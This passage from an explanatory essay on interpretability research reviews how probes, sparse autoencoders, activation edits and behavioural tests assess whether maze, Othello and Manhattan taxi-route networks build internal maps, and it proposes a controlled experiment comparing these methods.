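Researchers can also avoid artificial values by copying activations from another real run. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) did this with a network that isn't a transformer and was trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. Replacing the activations that track the cheese with those from another maze had no effect if the cheese was in the same place in both. If it was somewhere else, the network behaved as if the cheese had moved there, unless that location was far from where the cheese had been during training. The first result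 is a control, showing that the replacement itself didn't disrupt the network.

### An experiment that could settle it

A fair comparison of SAEs and probes would use both on the same network, layer and tokens. Terry's semicolon tokens after the first layer would be a good place to start. The edits should also leave the maze as ordinary as possible.

One way to do this is to swap a connection instead of adding or removing one. In the 3×3 example, the semicolon at position 20 follows (0,0)–(1,0). Suppose the edit replaces that connection with (1,0)–(1,1). The maze still has eight connections and no loops, and the semicolon still represents only one connection. The shortest path should fall from seven steps to five:

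```
before: (1,0) (0,0) (0,1) (1,1) (1,2) (2,2) (2,1) (2,0)
after:  (1,0) (1,1) (1,2) (2,2) (2,1) (2,0)
```

The altered maze is one that the library could have generated, so the researcher can also run the network on its actual prompt. That provides a natural vector for the same semicolon, which makes it possible to measure how well each artificial edit imitates the real thing. The main comparisons would be:

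| Source of the edit | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Linear probe directions | Test the method that reportedly failed |
| Difference-in-means directions | Test labels with a proper writing direction |
| SAE feature directions | Test the method that worked |
| Directions for unrelated connections | Check for general disruption |
| The whole vector from the altered prompt | Estimate the best result an edit at this token can achieve |

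Each method should use the same labelled mazes to find its directions or choose its features. The researcher should tune the size of each method's edits on separate mazes, then compare the methods on new mazes where the swap changes the path. Without tuning, one method could score better just because its default edit size happened to work well.

If the whole natural vector fails to change Terry's path, the semicolon is the wrong place to edit, or not the only place that matters, and the failure doesn't count against any of the methods. If it succeeds and all three kinds of direction do about equally well, the SAE's apparent advantage over probes probably came from the choice of token. If only the linear probe does badly, the problem is using a direction meant for reading activations to edit them. If SAE directions also clearly beat the difference-in-means directions, that would be real evidence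 that SAEs are better.

An experiment on Stan would test the explanation based on its compositional code. Subtracting the generic semicolon direction from a probe's direction should make the probe's edits work better, and the same correction might improve the SAE edits. The researcher would have to choose mazes that Stan can already solve, so that its difficulty with long prompts doesn't affect the results.

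The last step would be to return to jirpy and train an SAE at the marker that opens the path. If editing the SAE's features fails there too, but works at the semicolons, the original probes may have found a copy of the maze that the network doesn't use to choose a route.

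## What do failures of behaviour show about an internal map?

Probes, SAEs and interventions require access to a network's activations. Some researchers prefer to judge a world model by the network's behaviour instead. If a network has a correct map and uses it, its answers should be consistent with each other, and it should still work when someone forces it off its usual route. Testing this doesn't require a guess about how the network stores the map.

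*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) took this approach with three of the Manhattan transformers that Beckmann and colleagues later examined. The street map had 4,580 intersections. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks. All three almost always predicted a legal turn, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

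A network can make legal moves almost every time without representing the board. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A network that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, but if each column can hold 1,000 discs, its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions.

### Two routes to the same place

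Two positions may allow the same next move and differ only several moves later, so Vafa and colleagues compared longer continuations. Their compression test uses two routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination, and the network should allow the same continuations after both. Their distinction test uses two routes that end in different places. If a continuation is legal from only one of those places, the network should allow it after the route that ends there but not after the other. A continuation counts as allowed if the network gives every turn in it a probability above 1%.

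Both tests adapt naturally to mazes. The eight connections of the 3×3 example can be listed in 8! × 2⁸ (about 10.3 million) ways, and a network with a map should produce the same path for all of them. For a distinction test, suppose (0,2) opened onto (0,1) instead of (1,2). The usual seven-step path would be the same in both mazes. But with (0,2) as the origin, the shortest path would take four steps in the original maze and six in the altered one.

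A third test introduced detours. At each turn, with a set probability, the researchers replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest.

| Training routes | Position read correctly by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction (precision / recall) | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 6% | 0% |
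| Shortest, with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 100% | 51% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by 6,400 routes from each network. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. Even for the random-walk network, the map included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. As a control, they took correct routes and randomly relabelled turns at the network's error rate. This gave a map much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network's errors did not come only from occasional slips in using a correct map.

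The evidence of a faulty map is much stronger for the two networks trained on shortest routes, which failed almost completely with only 10% detours. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 93% of the time when the researchers replaced half of its turns with its least preferred ones, which would be surprising if its map were as inaccurate as the drawing.

The tests can also find differences that probes miss. Vafa and colleagues applied them to two networks from the first Othello study, which had similar results on legal moves and probes. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, and the one trained on tournament games scored 0.00. When they replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the random-game network completed 97% of games legally, and the tournament network completed 5%.

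### What a network learns next

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) proposed a different behavioural test. People who understand how a system works can usually learn new facts about it from a few examples, so they gave networks small new tasks whose answers depended only on the true state of the world and examined how the networks generalised. They call this test an inductive bias probe, although it doesn't read activations.

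For Othello, they assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on a few examples, and recorded its predictions for other games. They repeated this many times with new labels, then calculated two scores. One is higher when the network gives the same label to different games that reach the same board, and the other is higher when it doesn't consistently give the same label to different boards.

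A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62, where 1 is perfect. Networks were especially likely to treat two boards alike if both had the same legal moves. Networks fine-tuned to output the full board often made errors that left the set of legal moves unchanged.

In another experiment, a transformer predicted the orbits of simulated planets almost perfectly. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational forces and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. They got a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems.

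This test avoids the problem of whether to label pieces as black and white or as "mine" and "yours", because its result depends only on whether two boards are the same.

However, the scores are hard to interpret. A transformer trained from random weights on only the small tasks scored 0.71 and 0.84, as well as or better than the one already trained on Othello. It can't have had a map of the board, so the scores don't measure whether a network has one. The drop from 0.84 to 0.62 supports the claim that training on Othello makes a network merge different boards. But the network could also have learned a shortcut to the new labels during fine-tuning, bypassing a map that it uses for its original task.

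### Language models and the format of a maze

*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* tests large language models in a similar spirit. If a model builds a map of a maze, the format of the maze shouldn't matter much. The study, from April 2026, gave four models 50 mazes of each size, either as a list of connections or as a grid drawn with text characters. These were the results when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning:

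| Model | 5×5, list | 5×5, drawn | 7×7, list | 7×7, drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86% | 34% | 80% | 16% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 78% | 26% | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% | 40% | 14% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 32% | 24% | 16% |

On 6×6 mazes, Gemini scored 78% with lists and 28% with drawings. GPT-5-mini was the exception, with similarly low scores in both formats. The researchers conclude that language models don't develop robust spatial world models. They acknowledge, however, that they didn't examine the models' internals and that a model might encode the layout without using it consistently.

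Another, less interesting explanation for the gap between formats is that the models had to answer in coordinates, which the list states and the drawing doesn't. A model that miscounts rows and columns in the drawing will give a wrong path even if it could have solved the maze with a correct count.

Newer results support this explanation for some models. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, tested models on pictures of mazes. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31% of them from the picture, and 90% when it received the correct grid as text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 6% to 80%. GPT-5.5 solved 96% from pictures, but only 15% with its reasoning switched off. When reasoning, it typically copied the picture into a text grid and then searched the grid step by step. Its success is weak evidence of a map in its activations, because it had written out a map as text.

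*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (November 2026) uses behaviour more carefully to separate possible causes of failure. Its mazes contain keys, doors, switches and gates, and the models have to discover what each one does. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 18 of 100 episodes, but neither solved any of the 35 mazes with a switch and gate. Three other models stood on a working switch in 38 of 105 episodes and flipped it only twice, although they opened 15 doors with keys. Switches and keys take similar actions to use, so the models' main difficulty was probably working out what a switch does.

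Some wrong answers are not evidence of a bad map. Potapov (2026), in *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets*, argues that accuracy below 100% shows that a network hasn't fully learned the rules of its environment. That is reasonable for Potapov's main task, predicting where a move leads, but too strict for finding shortest paths. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), a small solver gave 33 wrong answers on a set of hard mazes, and 31 of them were valid paths to the goal that crossed no walls but were longer than necessary.

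### The streets inside the Manhattan network

In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues published a detailed analysis of the random-walk network from the 2024 study. Their nearest-average readout decoded 99.6% of intersections. That alone didn't rebut Vafa and colleagues, who had already read the taxi's position with 99% accuracy and still judged the map incoherent. A network could track the taxi's position without representing how the intersections connect.

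The researchers therefore tested the streets directly:

1. They gave the network a very short prompt and replaced most of its activations with averages, so that no particular route affected the result.
2. They inserted the direction for one intersection.
3. They supplied a legal move, such as "N".
4. They measured which of the 4,516 intersection directions grew most.

Across 8,934 streets, the correct next intersection ranked first in 76.6% of cases and in the top five in 93.3%. Linear probes trained to predict where each move would lead were correct 89.2% of the time, even for starting intersections they had not been trained on. Random guessing among thousands of intersections would almost never be right.

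A map of streets doesn't tell a taxi which way to go. For that, the network uses the goal compass, the circular code for the destination's bearing. To find it, the researchers sorted activations into 16 groups by bearing, averaged each group to get a vector **μ**_b, and combined the averages into two axes:

**v**_cos = Σ_b cos(θ_b) **μ**_b

**v**_sin = Σ_b sin(θ_b) **μ**_b,

where θ_b is the bearing at the centre of group *b*. The angle of an activation in this plane gave the destination's bearing with a median error of 18.1°. When the researchers set the angle themselves, the taxi headed in the chosen direction with the same median error. Deleting the plane cut arrivals at destinations 18 to 32 moves away from 94% to 23%, while deleting a random plane had almost no effect.

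The researchers first found the compass without supervision, when some features of a sparse autoencoder responded to the destination's bearing. This led them to extract the compass using labels.

### Moving the taxi without driving it

To check that the network uses its record of the taxi's position, the researchers tried to change that record. Suppose the taxi is at X, one move west of its destination D, and that another intersection, T, is one move north of D:

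```
          T
          |
          | S
          v
X --E-->  D
```

From X, the right move is east, and from T it is south. The researchers added the direction for T to the residual stream and subtracted the direction for X:

**x** + α **u**_T − β **u**_X.

The edit succeeded if the network's next move was the one that leads from T to the destination.

The edit worked in 93.0% of 200 cases when it used difference-in-means directions. Edits with random intersection directions produced the same move in 8.0% of cases, and the network never made that move without an edit. Edits with the directions of trained linear probes worked in at most 59.0% of cases at any layer tested.

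The size of the edit could explain part of this gap. The researchers tried 25 combinations of α and β for the difference-in-means directions, and success ranged from 49.0% to 93.0%. Setting α to 1 and β to 1.5 gave 82.5%. They scaled the probe directions by a different rule and don't report a similar search for them.

The network trained on shortest routes provides further evidence:

| Direction | Position read correctly | Successful edits |
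|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 92.3% | 20.5% |
| Difference-in-means | 53.9% | 35.5% |
| No edit | – | 2.5% |

Here the probe was much better at reading the position and worse at changing it. This fits the idea that the failed maze interventions tried to change information using a direction suited to reading it. Both kinds of direction need labels. Beckmann and colleagues didn't include SAE directions in the comparison, so it doesn't show whether those would have worked better still.

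### How a network with a good map makes illegal turns

If the random-walk network has the right streets and uses them, something else must explain its failures. Beckmann and colleagues trace most of them to interference between intersections. The network packs 4,516 intersection directions into a small part of its residual stream, where 244 dimensions account for 90% of the directions' variance. The average angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour is 48.1°, so activating one intersection partly activates others.

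The effect is easy to calculate. Let **u**_T be the direction of the true intersection, with length 1, and let *w* be the strength of the signal along it. Let **n** be everything else in the residual stream, at right angles to **u**_T. A wrong intersection with direction **u**_L gets a higher reading than the true one if

**n** · **u**_L > *w*(1 − **u**_T · **u**_L).

For a typical nearest neighbour, **u**_T · **u**_L is about 0.67, so the noise has to exceed only a third of *w*. The researchers repaired weak signals by raising *w* to 509, which leaves a margin of about 169. In one common type of failure, the median *w* was 244, which leaves a margin of only 81.

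When the network confuses an intersection with one represented by a similar direction, it usually does no harm, because such intersections tend to have the same legal moves. The network also uses its record of several earlier positions, which often corrects the mistake within a few moves. The confusion does harm when the signal is so weak that the network mistakes the intersection for a less similar one.

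Illegal turns happen mostly on rides unlike those in training. The routes behind the reconstructed map joined points a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. Only 0.1% of ordinary rides involved a taxi that had already made 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such situations made up 5.4% of the test but accounted for 57.4% of the rides that ended in an illegal turn. The position signal became much weaker in these situations, and noise also grew with the number of moves.

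The researchers sorted 1,681 illegal turns by cause, then removed the noise from the part of the residual stream that represents position:

| Type of failure | Share of illegal turns | What happened | Cut in illegal-turn probability without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal slip | 25% | A wrong but partly similar intersection was most active | 80% |
| Silent slip | 24% | The true intersection was most active, but others promoted an illegal turn | 90% |
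| Full corruption | 29% | The signal was very weak and an unrelated intersection was most active | 63% |
| Give-up slip | 16% | A signal to stop appeared late in the ride, along with high noise | 74% |

This may also explain the result of Vafa and colleagues' noise control. Random relabelling spreads wrong turns evenly over the routes, but the network's errors are concentrated on long rides and often come from confusing two particular intersections. The network's errors could therefore distort the reconstructed map much more than the same number of random ones.

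The other two tests had similar problems. A single forced detour didn't noticeably disturb the network's record of its position. But the turn the network ranked lowest usually led away from the destination, so repeated detours produced the long, unfamiliar rides on which the signal weakens.

In the compression test, the network correctly identified the shared intersection after both routes in all 146 pairs that the researchers inspected, including the 94 that failed the test. The failures depended on the length of the continuation. When the researchers kept the routes the same and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

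Part of that fall comes from the scoring rule, under which a pair passes only if every turn in 30 continuations is acceptable after both routes. If one turn in 1,000 failed, independently of the others, about 60% of pairs would pass with continuations of 17 turns, but only about 8% with continuations of 86 turns. Vafa and colleagues had seen a similar effect, as the random-walk network scored 100% when they compared only the next turn. Researchers still use the score to measure internal consistency, for example in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026).

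As a final check, Beckmann and colleagues added the direction for the true intersection after every move:

| Test | Original network | With its true position supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Rides with no illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Arrivals despite forced detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

All three improved, as the explanation predicts, but by very different amounts. The edit eliminated about two-thirds of the failures in the first test but only about a quarter in the second. A stronger or better-placed edit might eliminate more failures, but for now, weak position signals explain the illegal turns better than they explain the failures to arrive.

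### From having a model to modelling

The researchers overturned the earlier conclusion mostly by using labelled directions. They assumed that the network stored intersections, streets and bearings, and tests based on each assumption succeeded. But they couldn't have explained the failures with a list of decodable intersections. They had to examine the angles between directions, find out which past positions the network used, and sort the errors into types that nobody had specified beforehand. They needed labels at nearly every step of this exploration too, since they could measure noise only by knowing the taxi's true position.

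Beckmann and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask how a network models its world instead of whether it has a world model. A yes-or-no answer would hide the fact that a network can have some of the abilities involved without the others. For example, the two networks trained on shortest routes have a working goal compass but represent intersections and streets poorly.

Better behaviour doesn't always mean a better map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) retrained the random-walk network in a narrower form, and Beckmann and colleagues compared the two. The two networks' decoding scores were almost identical, but the narrower one coped better with detours and lost its position on 0.56% of moves in the map test, compared with 1.52% for the original. It had also made six passes through the training data instead of one, which may be why it was more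 reliable.

However, a researcher could excuse almost any failure by claiming that the network has a faithful map but uses it badly, and without targeted tests this claim would be very hard to refute. Beckmann and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by predicting which edits should repair each type of error and comparing them with random edits of the same size.

Some behavioural criticisms still hold. Vafa and colleagues define recovering a world model as allowing exactly the sequences that are legal in that world, and the random-walk network still fails this test, whatever its activations contain. A map that the network loses track of on long rides is also of little use to someone who wants reliable directions through roadworks. The original conclusion largely holds for the networks trained on shortest routes. Linear probes could read the taxi's position from these networks, but probes for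 the next intersection were right at most 23.5% of the time.

The critic could also ask for evidence of transfer. Beckmann and colleagues show that the random-walk network uses its map for the task it was trained on, but they don't test whether the map would help the network learn a new task about the same streets. The inductive-bias test could test this if it included an untrained network for comparison.

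Behaviour alone can't locate the fault, but the maze networks offer a good opportunity to try both approaches together. Stan fails on long connection lists, where its attention heads start to collect the wrong pair of cells. A researcher could write the correct connection into each of those late semicolons and let Stan continue. If it then solved the maze, the fault would lie in how it reads the list. If it still failed, the fault would lie in how it stores or uses the map, and the critic's case would be stronger.
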